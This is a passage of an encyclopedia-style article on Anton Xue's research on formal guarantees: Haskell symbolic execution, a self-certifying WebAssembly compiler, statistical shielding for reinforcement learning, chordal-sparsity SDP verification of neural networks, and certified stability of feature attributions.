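# Anton Xue: Research on Formal Guarantees for Neural Networks and Language Models

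## Education, early work and research aims

Anton Xue is a computer scientist who works on formal guarantees for machine learning, meaning proofs about the behaviour of neural networks and language models. He received his PhD from the University of Pennsylvania in 2025 and then became a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Texas at Austin. On his website, he gives his goal as making AI systems "safe and robust using ideas from formal methods, optimization, and more". In formal methods, a branch of computer science, researchers treat programs as mathematical objects and prove things about them. Xue began in this field, working on ordinary programs, and later turned to neural networks.

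A few terms recur throughout his work. A formal guarantee (or certificate) is a mathematically proved statement about how a system behaves over a stated set of inputs, sometimes with a stated probability. It covers the whole set, including inputs that nobody has tested. A specification states precisely what counts as correct behaviour, for instance "this sorting function returns a list as long as the one it received". Verification means proving that a system meets its specification. Even if the proof is correct, the specification may be too weak. For example, a function that returned a list of zeros of the right length would meet the specification above.

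The Lipschitz constant of a function bounds how much its output can change per unit of change in its input. In symbols, L is a Lipschitz constant of f if ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y. If L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3. A classifier gives each possible label a score and picks the label with the highest. If no score can move by more than 0.3 and the top label leads by more than 0.6, an input change of 0.1 cannot alter the prediction. Xue (2025) points out in his dissertation, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, that the constant is often intractable to compute for a real network and hard even to approximate.

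### Yale, internships and Pennsylvania

Xue studied computer science and mathematics at Yale from 2015 to 2019, where he did research on program analysis with Ruzica Piskac. Xue (2024) lists his research internships in a CV. At the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in 2017, he applied model checking, a systematic search through the states a system can reach, to the firmware of 3D printers. At Harvard in 2018, he wrote a formal account of how programs in the statistical language R execute. He worked on a compiler at Nokia Bell Labs in the summer of 2019. Only the last internship, at SRI International in 2022, dealt with neural networks, which he tried to verify using convex optimization (minimising bowl-shaped functions, where any local minimum is also the global one).

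Xue won a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship in 2019 and started his PhD at the University of Pennsylvania the same year. His supervisors were Rajeev Alur, who works on formal methods and won the Knuth Prize in 2024, and Eric Wong, a machine learning researcher. In his dissertation's acknowledgements, Xue credits Wong with guiding his first steps in machine learning and Nikolai Matni with introducing him to convex optimization. The dissertation is dated 2025 and Xue describes the degree as complete on his website, though a university page about Alur still lists him as a PhD student.

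### Explaining why a proof failed

Xue's undergraduate research was on G2, a symbolic execution engine for the programming language Haskell. Symbolic execution runs a program on placeholders instead of actual inputs. Wherever the program branches on a placeholder, the engine follows both branches and records the condition that leads into each. If a branch ends in an error, the engine passes the recorded conditions to a constraint solver, which looks for actual values that satisfy all of them. Any values it finds are a counterexample, an input on which the program breaks its specification.

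Haskell complicates this because it is a lazy language, which computes a value only when another computation needs it. In *Lazy Counterfactual Symbolic Execution*, Hallahan, Xue and colleagues (2019) give the example of a function that ignores its argument and returns 10, called with an argument that would trigger an error if evaluated. An engine that evaluates arguments first reports a failure that no Haskell run can produce. Such an engine can also miss real failures, since Haskell programs may use infinite lists, which the engine would unfold forever. G2 evaluates each expression only as far as the next branch requires. Hallahan and colleagues proved that symbolic execution done this way can reach a crash exactly when some concrete run of the program can.

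The paper's more original idea concerns correct programs that a verifier rejects. Many verifiers check one function at a time and rely only on the contracts of the other functions. Suppose a function called incr adds 1 to its input, but its contract guarantees only that a non-negative input gives a non-negative result. A second function, main, applies incr twice, and its contract says that it returns x + 2. The verifier rejects this correct code because a function that turned 0 into 0 would also satisfy incr's contract, and main(0) would then be 0. No input to the real program produces the failure, so an ordinary search for counterexamples finds nothing and the programmer has to guess the cause.

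G2 handles this by giving each called function two versions, the real body and a stand-in that may return anything the contract allows. If the stand-in leads to an error but the real body never does, the contract is too weak, and G2 prints a counterexample such as `main(0) = 0 if incr(0) = 0`. Once the programmer strengthens `incr`'s contract to "returns x + 1", the proof succeeds.

Hallahan and colleagues evaluated G2 on 7,550 verification errors from the homework of graduate students at the University of California, San Diego, who were using the verifier LiquidHaskell. G2 found a counterexample for 97.7% of the errors, in 17.6 seconds on average. The counterexample was an actual failing input for 57.6% of all the errors, and was of the "if incr(0) = 0" kind for 40.1%. To check whether the second kind blamed the right function, they used 1,984 cases for which the logs also held a later version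 of the student's file that passed. In 96.1% of these, the repair had given the verifier a stronger contract exactly where G2 placed the blame. The logs came from a 2015 class, so G2's messages could not have influenced the repairs, which makes this a better test than a user survey would have been.

If G2 finds a concrete counterexample, the program definitely fails on that input. Finding none does not verify the program, because G2 explores only to a limited depth and had two minutes per function in the evaluation.

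### A compiler that proves each of its steps

When a compiler translates a program, it also rewrites it to make it faster. Compilers need verification because a mistake in one rewrite can silently change what the program does. The work at Bell Labs targeted WebAssembly, a low-level language that all major browsers run. In *Towards a Self-Certifying Compiler for WebAssembly*, the slides for a student talk, Xue and Namjoshi described the language's unverified but widely used implementations as "things waiting to go wrong".

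Researchers have proved whole compilers correct for every possible input program, most famously CompCert for the language C, but such proofs take great effort. In *A Self-Certifying Compilation Framework for WebAssembly* (2021), Namjoshi and Xue cite about a person-year of work and 10,000 lines of proof script for a single standard transformation, which renames variables so that each has only one assignment. They chose a weaker guarantee. With each rewrite, their compiler emits a proof that this particular rewrite preserved the program's behaviour, and a separate program checks the proof.

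The proof is essentially a list of correspondences between the old program and the new one. The compiler marks checkpoints in both, placed so that every loop passes through at least one, and records how the two memories relate at matching checkpoints ("variable 2 here is variable 5 there"). For each stretch of code between checkpoints, the checker uses a solver to test whether a correspondence that holds at the start also holds at the end. No stretch contains a loop, so each check is finite. If every check passes, the correspondence holds for runs of any length, by induction. Namjoshi and Xue proved that a valid proof of this form makes the rewrite correct, meaning that any behaviour an outside observer could see in the new program was also possible in the old one.

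That guarantee holds with certainty if the checker, the solver and their model of WebAssembly are correct. But it covers only one rewrite of one program. The same compiler may rewrite the next program incorrectly, in which case the checker should reject the proof. In exchange, the method takes much less work. Xue and Namjoshi wrote the renaming transformation in about 700 lines of code and its proof generator in another 130, and they estimate that the two together took three person-weeks.

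Checking is the hard part of the method. On WebP, an image library with 953 functions, the renaming step produced 135,156 small lemmas, and the checker processed 135,088 of them in a little under four hours. After Namjoshi and Xue added a step that deletes unneeded writes to memory, the share fell to 86.8%, because many lemmas exceeded a size limit. The solver never found a false lemma, though in one configuration it returned no result for 101 of them. The leftover lemmas that the two researchers checked by hand were all valid. Still, a rewrite with even one unchecked lemma is unproven, however likely it is to be right. Because the researchers counted individual lemmas rather than functions with every lemma settled, the percentages probably overstate the method's success somewhat.

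### A backup for a learned controller

At Pennsylvania Xue also worked on robots, where chance enters and a proof of certain safety is usually out of reach. In reinforcement learning a system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trial and reward. Bastani, Li and Xue, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (2021), asked how to use such a policy on a robot without first proving it safe. (The conference programme lists Xue as third author, though his name is missing from the official proceedings page.)

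One example is a cart with a pole balanced on it, which should move as fast as possible without letting the pole fall. The learned policy drives fast and may be unsafe, while a backup policy only has to bring the cart to rest with the pole upright. Before each action, the algorithm runs K simulations with random disturbances, each consisting of one step of the learned policy followed by up to N steps of the backup policy. If every simulation avoids unsafe states and ends in a region where the backup policy can keep the cart safe, the cart takes the learned action; otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

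Bastani and colleagues use the Lipschitz constant to define that final region. A linear model approximates the robot well near a resting point, and engineers have standard controllers for linear systems. The constant bounds how fast the true dynamics and their derivatives can vary, which limits the error of the approximation. From that limit they compute a ball around the resting point that the controlled robot cannot leave.

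If the true chance of failure were above ε, the chance that K independent simulations all succeed would be at most (1 − ε)^K. So K only has to be large enough to bring this bound below a tolerance δ. When ε and δ are both 0.01, K is 459. Under the full theorem, with confidence at least 1 − δ over the algorithm's random simulations, the robot stays safe for ever with probability at least 1 − ε over the disturbances.

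For the guarantee to hold for ever, the allowances for the separate steps have to sum to ε, so they must shrink over time, and K grows as they shrink. With ε and δ at 0.01, the formula requires 837 simulations before the first action and more than 23 million before the hundredth. Bastani and colleagues expect practical implementations to keep the allowance constant instead. That gives a guarantee for each step but not for an unlimited run, because small risks accumulate. The theorem also assumes bounded disturbances and a good model of the robot, so it does not cover a gust of wind stronger than the assumed maximum. Within those limits, the method ran more than 100 times faster than an earlier one at the same level of confidence.

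### What trust requires

By the time he wrote his dissertation, Xue had moved to neural networks, which have no readable source code to reason about. Xue argues there that trust in such systems requires specification, verification and explanation, and that each fails without the others. Without a specification, nobody can say what counts as correct behaviour. This is a current problem for language models because people instruct them in ordinary, ambiguous language. A specification is "meaningless" unless someone verifies that the system adheres to it, and existing verification techniques scale poorly to current models. Even a verified system is still a black box to its users. Doctors, for example, want to know the basis for a diagnosis, but the usual methods of explaining a model's output are often unreliable.

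These links vary in strength. Verification needs a specification by definition. The converse, that a specification needs verification, seems overstated, since engineers routinely test software against specifications they cannot prove it meets and find real bugs that way, as G2 did. The case for explanation is the most debatable. With Xue's own compiler, once the checker has accepted a rewrite, nobody needs to know why the compiler made it, because the only requirement was that the program behave as before. For an image classifier, by contrast, nobody can define a picture of a dog in terms of pixels, so a proof can only establish something narrower, such as that small changes to the image do not change the label. Explanation matters for whatever the specification leaves out, which for a neural network is usually a great deal.

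The dissertation does not combine its three parts, on specification, verification and explanation, into one system. Its specifications are for language models and use a simple logic of if-then rules, while its verification methods apply to other networks and other properties. In the conclusion, Xue proposes a compiler that would translate the specifications into properties the verification methods could check, with certified explanations used to diagnose failed proofs. He describes the "ultimate challenge" as creating architectures and training methods designed for all three purposes from the start. His website and CV list nothing on AI policy.

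The chapters are ordered by argument rather than by publication date. Specification comes first, although it is based on a 2024 paper on language models. The verification chapter draws on work from 2022 and 2024 on chordal sparsity, a pattern of zeros that lets one large matrix constraint be split into several small ones. The chapters on explanation draw on papers from 2023 and 2025. No chapter covers the Haskell, compiler or robot projects.

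## Faster verification of neural networks, 2021 to 2024

In September 2021 Xue began working with Lars Lindemann, then also at Pennsylvania, on a practical obstacle to verification. Semidefinite programming gives tight bounds on a neural network's behavior but slows down sharply as the network grows. A semidefinite program (SDP) is a convex optimization problem in which a matrix of variables must have no negative eigenvalues. Solvers typically need time at least proportional to the cube of the matrix's size, so doubling the number of neurons makes the computation take at least eight times as long.

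Xue wrote two papers on this work with Alur. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) sped up LipSDP, a method for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant. *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* (Xue, Lindemann and Alur, 2022) did the same for DeepSDP, a method for proving safety. The journal Automatica published the second paper in 2024, and Xue added experiments in his dissertation.

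This work covers feedforward networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies an activation function to every entry. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of such a network is NP-hard, so researchers compute upper bounds instead. The quickest bound to compute is the product of the weight matrices' norms, where a matrix's norm is the most it can stretch a vector. This bound is usually loose because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction the most.

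### From a network to one matrix constraint

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The method compares two runs of a network on different inputs.

The first step bounds each activation. Suppose a neuron's input differs by a between the two runs, and its output differs by b. The slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1, so b lies between 0 and a, and therefore b(a − b) ≥ 0. The same inequality holds for many other functions, including common activations such as tanh. A bound derived from it covers all of these functions, so it is valid for the real network but may be larger than necessary.

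The second step is to write the Lipschitz condition in the same form. If the inputs differ by d and the outputs by e, the condition is ‖e‖² − L²‖d‖² ≤ 0.

In the third step, LipSDP multiplies each activation inequality by a non-negative number (a multiplier) and adds the results to the left side of the Lipschitz condition. The added terms are never negative, so if the total is never positive, the Lipschitz condition holds. Mathematicians call this argument the S-procedure. The total is a quadratic expression in the differences at all the neurons, and a single matrix Z can represent it. The total is never positive exactly when Z has no positive eigenvalues. The solver then looks for the multipliers that allow the smallest L².

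LipSDP gives a tighter bound than multiplying norms for the two-neuron network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x| and has Lipschitz constant 1. Both weight matrices have norm √2, so multiplying norms gives a bound of 2. For LipSDP, let d be the difference between two inputs, and let b₁ and b₂ be the resulting differences in the two neurons' outputs. The activation inequalities are b₁(d − b₁) ≥ 0 and b₂(−d − b₂) ≥ 0. Doubling both left-hand sides and adding them to (b₁ + b₂)² − d² gives −(d − b₁ + b₂)², which is never positive. Therefore (b₁ + b₂)² ≤ d², which proves the exact bound L = 1.

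The original LipSDP also allowed inequalities that couple pairs of neurons, which made the estimates even tighter. In experiments, Xue and colleagues found that adding more of these pairs improved the estimate by at least a factor of ten. After publication, they learned of a counterexample by Pauli and colleagues and added a footnote explaining that, in general, only the version without pairs certifies the Lipschitz constant. The tighter estimates are therefore not guaranteed to be valid bounds. The counterexample does not affect Xue and colleagues' analysis of the matrix's structure, and the dissertation uses only the version without pairs.

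Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas developed DeepSDP to check whether every input in a given set leads to a safe output. It follows one run of the network instead of comparing two. If an input coordinate x must lie between l and u, then (x − l)(u − x) ≥ 0, and DeepSDP adds such inequalities to those for the activations. The safety condition might require a weighted sum of the outputs to stay below a threshold. If the solver finds suitable multipliers, the network is safe on the whole set, but it may also be safe when the solver finds none, because the inequalities only approximate the network.

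### Splitting the matrix

Z has one row and one column for each neuron and each input. An entry can be non-zero only if the sum multiplies the two corresponding quantities. Each activation inequality involves one neuron and the layer before it, and the Lipschitz condition involves the input and the last hidden layer separately, so the sum never multiplies, for example, a neuron in layer 2 by one in layer 5. The non-zero entries therefore lie in overlapping square blocks down the diagonal, one for each pair of adjacent layers.

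An exact split requires the matrix's zeros to form a chordal pattern. The pattern can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each row of the matrix and a line between two dots wherever the matrix may have a non-zero entry. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more dots has a line between two dots that are not neighbours on the loop. By a standard theorem, a matrix with a chordal pattern has no positive eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of smaller matrices that also have none. Each smaller matrix covers one maximal clique, a group of dots that are all joined to one another and that no other dot can be added to.

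In LipSDP, the maximal cliques are the pairs of adjacent layers. Chordal-LipSDP replaces the one large constraint with a small constraint for each pair, plus an equation requiring the pieces to add up to Z. Xue and colleagues proved that both versions give the same bound. The 2019 paper's cruder method for deep networks was to cut them into five-layer sections and multiply the sections' Lipschitz constants, which generally loosens the bound.

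For a network with 20 inputs and 50 hidden layers of 20 neurons, LipSDP has one constraint of size 51 × 20 = 1,020, while Chordal-LipSDP has 50 constraints of size 40. If the computation grows exactly with the cube of a constraint's size, it is proportional to 1,020³, or about 1.06 billion, for LipSDP and 50 × 40³, or 3.2 million, for Chordal-LipSDP. The split version therefore needs about 330 times less computation, not counting the work added by the equation that links the pieces.

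DeepSDP needs an extra step because a safety condition may relate the output to the input, for example by limiting how much longer the output vector is than the input. This creates entries that link the first and last layers and close the chain into a ring, which has no shortcuts. Newton and Papachristodoulou had avoided the problem in 2021 by allowing conditions on the output only. Xue and colleagues instead added the missing shortcuts by treating all entries between the last hidden layer and the other layers as non-zero. This loses no accuracy, because an entry that may be non-zero can still be zero. However, the blocks are larger, since each now contains two adjacent layers, the last layer, and a constant. In the example, one constraint of size 1,021 becomes 49 of size 61, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 96.

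A further version, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, forces some of those entries back to zero inside each block, which splits the blocks again into pieces no larger than 41. Any solution to it is also a solution to DeepSDP, so its guarantees are sound. Nobody has proved the converse, so its bounds could in principle be looser than DeepSDP's.

To check this, Xue compared the answers on 25 networks of width 10. The two chordal versions' deviations from DeepSDP's answer were correlated with each other above 0.99 under both solvers he used, and he concluded that the versions are equivalent for practical purposes. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Chordal-DeepSDP provably has the same optimum as DeepSDP, so its deviations can only be numerical error, and a few large errors can dominate a correlation. On a logarithmic scale, where small errors count as much as large ones, the correlation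 under one of the solvers falls to 0.78.

### Running times

For the dissertation Xue generated random ReLU networks with widths from 5 to 20 and depths from 10 to 50 hidden layers, using five random seeds for each size. He ran every version with two solvers. SCS takes many cheap steps, while MOSEK uses an interior-point method, which takes fewer and costlier ones. The safety experiments asked for the furthest that the output could move in a random direction when each input varied by up to 0.01 around zero. The mean times in seconds were:

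| Solver | Version | Compilation | Solving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCS | DeepSDP | 1.5 | 805.1 | 806.6 |
| SCS | Chordal-DeepSDP | 176.9 | 18.5 | 195.4 |
| SCS | Chordal-DeepSDP-2 | 183.4 | 12.1 | 195.5 |
| MOSEK | DeepSDP | 2.2 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| MOSEK | Chordal-DeepSDP | 263.7 | 54.1 | 317.8 |
| MOSEK | Chordal-DeepSDP-2 | 289.2 | 11.3 | 300.5 |

With the SCS solver, splitting the matrix made solving 44 times faster, or 66 times faster with the second decomposition. Including the time software takes to translate the problem into the solver's format, the speedup was only about fourfold. The fastest option overall was the original DeepSDP with the MOSEK solver, at about 14 seconds.

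Xue attributes the long compilation to CVXPY, the Python package he used to pass problems to the solvers. He notes that the Julia code for the earlier papers had no such delay. Compilation accounts for most of the gap in total time, but it does not explain all of MOSEK's results. Even without compilation time, Chordal-DeepSDP took almost five times as long as DeepSDP, and Chordal-DeepSDP-2 only matched DeepSDP. A likelier reason is the difference between the solvers. SCS computes eigenvalues for every constrained matrix at each step, so smaller matrices help it directly. The time MOSEK takes for each step also depends on the number of equations, and splitting the matrix adds many.

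The Julia experiments, which did not use CVXPY, support the same conclusion. Xue and colleagues trained networks to predict how a cart with a pole on it moves in one time step, then chained up to 30 copies together to predict up to 30 steps, giving up to 120 hidden layers. At first DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on a matrix of size 484, even on a server with 692 gigabytes. They then used a package to rewrite the problem in its dual form, an equivalent problem in which variables and constraints trade places. This often made DeepSDP more than ten times faster, and it beat Chordal-DeepSDP on nearly all the larger networks. Only Chordal-DeepSDP-2 was still faster on the deep ones. With a good solver and a well-prepared problem, the first decomposition does not help, and the case for the method depends on the second, which has no proof of equivalence.

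For Lipschitz constants, the dissertation describes speedups of more than tenfold with SCS on the deepest networks of width 20. Its table lists average times of 0.168 seconds for LipSDP and 0.146 for Chordal-LipSDP, but its plots show times reaching hundreds of seconds, so the table and plots cannot both be right. The 2022 experiments, on 50 random networks, are more useful. Xue and colleagues found Chordal-LipSDP much faster beyond a depth of about 20, but not necessarily faster at depths of 10 or less, where there are too few blocks to offset the overhead.

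### Verification in 2025 and 2026

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, instead computes linear upper and lower bounds for each layer and carries them through the network, which graphics processors do very quickly. These bounds are often looser than those from an SDP. When they don't settle a question, the program splits it into cases, such as positive and negative inputs to a ReLU neuron, and bounds each case separately.

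This approach won the field's annual competition in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. None of the 13 tools' descriptions mentions semidefinite programming. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

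The largest network in the 2026 benchmarks, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, although some of its problems change only a single pixel. Xue's largest dissertation networks had 1,000 hidden neurons and about 21,000 parameters, and the largest in the 2022 Lipschitz experiments had about 120,000 parameters. Chordal decomposition cannot scale to VGG-16 because it does not help with wide layers. VGG-16 takes 150,528 input values, so the first block alone would have more than 22 billion entries. The method suits deep, narrow networks, such as those that chain together many steps of a robot simulation.

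Even α,β-CROWN has trouble with some much smaller networks. Kaulen ran it on 60,000 problems from six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, and it timed out on 2,994 with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Ladner and colleagues also counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. They hope eventually to require a proof for every property a tool reports as true, much as Xue's WebAssembly compiler supplied proofs for its rewrites.

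Linear bounds work well when the limit on a perturbation applies to each pixel separately, but they are loose when it applies to the overall length of the change. Semidefinite methods still have an advantage in the second case. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) builds an SDP's tighter estimate into the fast layer-by-layer procedure. It handled networks with over 2 million parameters and 65,000 neurons, which are too large for conventional SDP methods.

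SDPs remain a standard way to estimate Lipschitz constants. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) describes them as a leading efficient method, and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) widens the range of activations they cover, a direction that Xue recommends in his dissertation. Newer methods need fewer computing resources than chordal splitting. *ECLipsE* (2024) processes the network one layer at a time, so its memory use does not grow with depth, as *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) notes. Its estimates are comparable to those of earlier methods, but it has no special treatment for the convolutional layers common in image models. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), methods based on LipSDP still scaled much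 worse than multiplying norms.

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder for every method to verify. The α,β-CROWN team kept the models in the competition's main transformer benchmark to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters because larger ones are so difficult to verify. Xue lists extending chordal decomposition to transformers as future work. In his research on explanations, he instead used smoothing, which limits a model's sensitivity by averaging its outputs over randomly altered inputs and doesn't require analyzing its weights.

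## Guarantees for explanations of model predictions, 2023 to 2026

A feature attribution explains a prediction by scoring how much each feature, or part of the input, mattered. Image features are usually square patches, and text features are words or pieces of words. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs for inputs near the one being explained. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes with each feature. Users often keep only the top-scoring features, such as the top quarter, and treat those as the explanation.

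Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, started from a case where a feature attribution fails to explain a prediction. The image classifier Vision Transformer labeled a photograph "goldfish". According to Xue's dissertation, it was 98.7% confident on the full photograph and still 95.9% confident when shown only the quarter of the patches that SHAP ranked most important. Restoring one more patch changed the label to "axolotl", a kind of salamander, at 55.1%. On a chest X-ray, one extra patch raised another classifier's probability of pneumonia from about 30% to 50%. If the selected patches accounted for the prediction, revealing a little more of the image should not overturn it.

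### A guarantee from random masks

An explanation has hard stability with radius r if adding up to r more features never changes the prediction. The 2023 paper calls this incremental stability. Ideally, r would be large enough to include all the remaining features, but checking that directly is infeasible. If an explanation selects 16 of an image's 64 patches, the other 48 can be added in 2⁴⁸ combinations, or about 280 trillion.

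Xue and colleagues instead wrap the classifier in a procedure they call Multiplicative Smoothing (MuS). MuS makes many masked copies of the input, keeping each feature with probability λ and setting the rest to zero. It then runs the classifier on every copy and averages the class probabilities to get the smoothed classifier's output.

Smoothing gives any classifier a Lipschitz constant of λ, meaning that adding one feature changes no class's probability by more than λ. Applying the same random mask to two explanations that differ in d features gives different results only if the mask keeps at least one of those features, which happens with probability at most λd. In that case a class's probability can change by at most 1, and otherwise it does not change. The average over masks therefore changes by at most λd.

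The certified radius follows from the lead of the top class. Let p₁ and p₂ be the smoothed probabilities of the two leading classes when the input contains only the explanation. Adding r features lowers p₁ by at most λr and raises p₂ by at most λr, so the top class keeps its place as long as 2λr is smaller than p₁ − p₂. This gives a radius of

r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ.

With λ = 1/4, the radius is twice the lead, so a lead of 0.6 covers one added feature. The lead cannot exceed 1, so the certificate covers at most two added features. This limit is one feature at λ = 1/2 and four at λ = 1/8.

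Large leads are also hard to get because the random mask is applied to an image that the explanation has already masked. If the explanation keeps 16 of 64 patches and λ is 1/4, the classifier receives about four patches at a time and must produce a large lead from them. Xue and colleagues certified larger radii for the opposite test, which starts from the full image and removes unselected patches.

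Computing the average exactly would take 2⁶⁴ runs if the mask treated each of the 64 patches independently. To avoid this, Xue and colleagues adapted a trick by Levine and Feizi. The method places the patches at fixed points around a circle and turns an arc, which covers a fraction λ of the circle, to 64 positions. In each position, the mask keeps the patches inside the arc. Every patch is kept in exactly a fraction λ of the positions, and the proof requires only this property. So 64 runs give the exact average, and the guarantee holds with certainty.

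For very small radii, brute force would also work. With 48 unselected patches, there are only 1,176 ways to add one or two, few enough to test on the original classifier. There are more than 213,000 ways to add up to four, so MuS, which needs 64 runs, has a clear advantage there. Xue and colleagues tested every single-patch addition when they compared MuS with the more common kind of smoothing, which adds noise to the input, and MuS produced stable explanations more often.

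### The cost in accuracy

Xue and colleagues tested MuS on 2,000 images each for Vision Transformer and ResNet50, an older type of image network, and on 2,000 tweets for the language model RoBERTa. They also attacked 250 of the image explanations, searching for additions that would change the label. The explanations often withstood additions of up to half the image, but a certificate can cover at most four of 64 patches, even at λ = 1/8. A failed attack does not prove that no such addition exists, but the gap suggests that the certificates are very conservative.

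The researchers described the cost in accuracy as small. Later measurements in Xue's dissertation, which include the smaller network ResNet18, look considerably worse:

| Classifier | Accuracy without smoothing | λ = 1/2 (certifies at most 1 feature) | λ = 1/4 (at most 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 79.0% | 61.2% | 34.7% |
| ResNet50 | 67.6% | 33.4% | 8.8% |
| ResNet18 | 59.3% | 22.5% | 6.9% |
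| RoBERTa | 75.3% | 65.7% | 48.2% |

At λ = 1/4, a certificate for ResNet50 applies to a classifier that is wrong on more than 90% of images. Training may explain part of the difference between the two accounts, since Xue and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on masked inputs for every value of λ in the 2023 tests. Xue thinks the two transformers, Vision Transformer and RoBERTa, probably lose less accuracy because their original training involved random masking.

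Masking causes a second problem, called missingness bias. Ordinary photographs rarely contain black squares, so a classifier may react to the squares as well as to the missing content. This bias can distort the scores from methods such as LIME and SHAP, which also work by hiding features, and it makes any test of stability harder to interpret. When the prediction changed from goldfish to axolotl, the cause may have been a poor explanation or the classifier's reaction to a mostly black picture.

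*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) proposes MCal, a lightweight remedy for missingness bias that applies a linear correction to the raw scores a classifier converts into probabilities. It works with any classifier, while earlier remedies took a lot of engineering. The paper calls the bias "superficial" because a linear correction was enough in the experiments, though the bias may be harder to remove from some kinds of model. MCal should combine well with MuS. The Lipschitz proof holds for any classifier, so researchers could correct a model first and then smooth it. They would have to recompute the certificates, because the corrected model can make different predictions.

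### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, gave up certainty to get guarantees that cover larger additions and apply to the original classifier. Their measure, the stability rate τᵣ, is the fraction of possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. A rate of 1 means hard stability. For LIME's explanation of one photograph of a dog, the rate was 1.00 for up to two added patches, 0.92 for up to three and 0.81 for up to eight. A hard stability test would show only that adding some set of three patches changes the prediction.

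The Stability Certification Algorithm (SCA) estimates the rate by sampling. It draws N random additions, runs the classifier on each and reports the fraction that kept the label. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that this estimate is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). Requiring that chance to be no more than δ gives

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε².

With ε and δ both at 0.1, this is 3.0 divided by 0.02, or 150 samples. If 95% of them keep the label, the true rate is between 85% and 100% with at least 90% confidence. The number of samples does not depend on image or model size, but it grows quickly with precision. Reducing the error to 0.01 at the same confidence would take about 15,000 samples.

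The guarantee covers random additions of patches and provides little information about the worst case. In these experiments, each image had 196 patches, of which the explanation selected 49. If exactly one of the other 147 patches always flipped the label when added, the stability rate for random additions of up to four patches would still be about 97%, because less than 3% of those additions would include that patch. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical guarantee may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

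Jin and colleagues also use SCA to certify what they misleadingly call hard stability. If all N samples keep the label, then with confidence 1 − δ at most a fraction ε of the possible additions would change it. The calculation is the same as for the simulated robot runs in Xue's earlier work, and it requires only 22 samples when ε and δ are both 0.1. But in the example above, 22 samples would all miss the bad patch about 55% of the time, and SCA would then certify the explanation even though adding that one patch changes the label. Jin and colleagues used 150 samples in their experiments, which lowers that chance to about 2%. For additions of one patch, sampling is unnecessary because testing all 147 takes fewer runs and gives a definite answer.

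### Comparing certificates and explanation methods

Jin and colleagues compared SCA with MuS, the only other algorithm for certifying stability at the time, on 2,000 images and 10,653 tweets. MuS cannot certify stability beyond a radius of 1/(2λ), whereas SCA gave informative rates for additions of up to 100 patches, more than half the image. On RoBERTa, MuS was competitive for small additions, but only with heavy smoothing (λ = 1/8).

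They conclude that SCA's guarantees are stronger than those of MuS, but their scores measure different things. MuS's score is the share of inputs for which it can prove that no addition changes the label. SCA's main score is the average share of additions that leave the label unchanged. If every explanation in a test failed on 5% of additions, MuS would score 0 and SCA about 0.95, and both scores would be correct. SCA's clearer advantage is that it certifies the classifier people actually use, at its full accuracy.

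SCA can also rank explanation methods, which MuS certificates mostly fail to do. On the image classifiers, LIME and SHAP were the most stable, followed by the gradient-based methods Integrated Gradients and MFABA. All four were more stable than a random choice of patches. On RoBERTa, the methods were hard to tell apart. Averages can hide large differences on a single input. For one image, LIME and SHAP selected largely the same patches, yet with up to two patches added, the stability rate was 0.37 for LIME and 0.76 for SHAP.

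A small amount of smoothing can still raise the stability rate. Jin and colleagues explain this by writing a classifier's output as a sum of contributions, one for each set of features, where a contribution counts only if the whole set is present. A random mask keeps all k features of a set with probability λᵏ, so smoothing multiplies that set's contribution by λᵏ. At λ = 1/2, a contribution that needs three patches shrinks to an eighth of its size, and newly added patches have less effect on the result.

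From this they prove that if the original rate is at least 1 − Q/γ, the smoothed rate is at least 1 − λQ/γ, where Q measures how much added features can contribute and γ is the distance to the point where the label changes. With λ = 1/2, a lower bound of 0.6 would rise to 0.8. The theorem treats γ as fixed, but smoothing a real classifier can also reduce γ, so the actual rate may not improve. In the experiments it generally did, most for the two ResNets. Jin and colleagues say that smoothing with λ of at least 0.5 "preserves accuracy". This seems to conflict with the table above, where ResNet50 loses half its accuracy at λ = 1/2, so values closer to 1 are safer.

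### Whether a stable explanation is a good one

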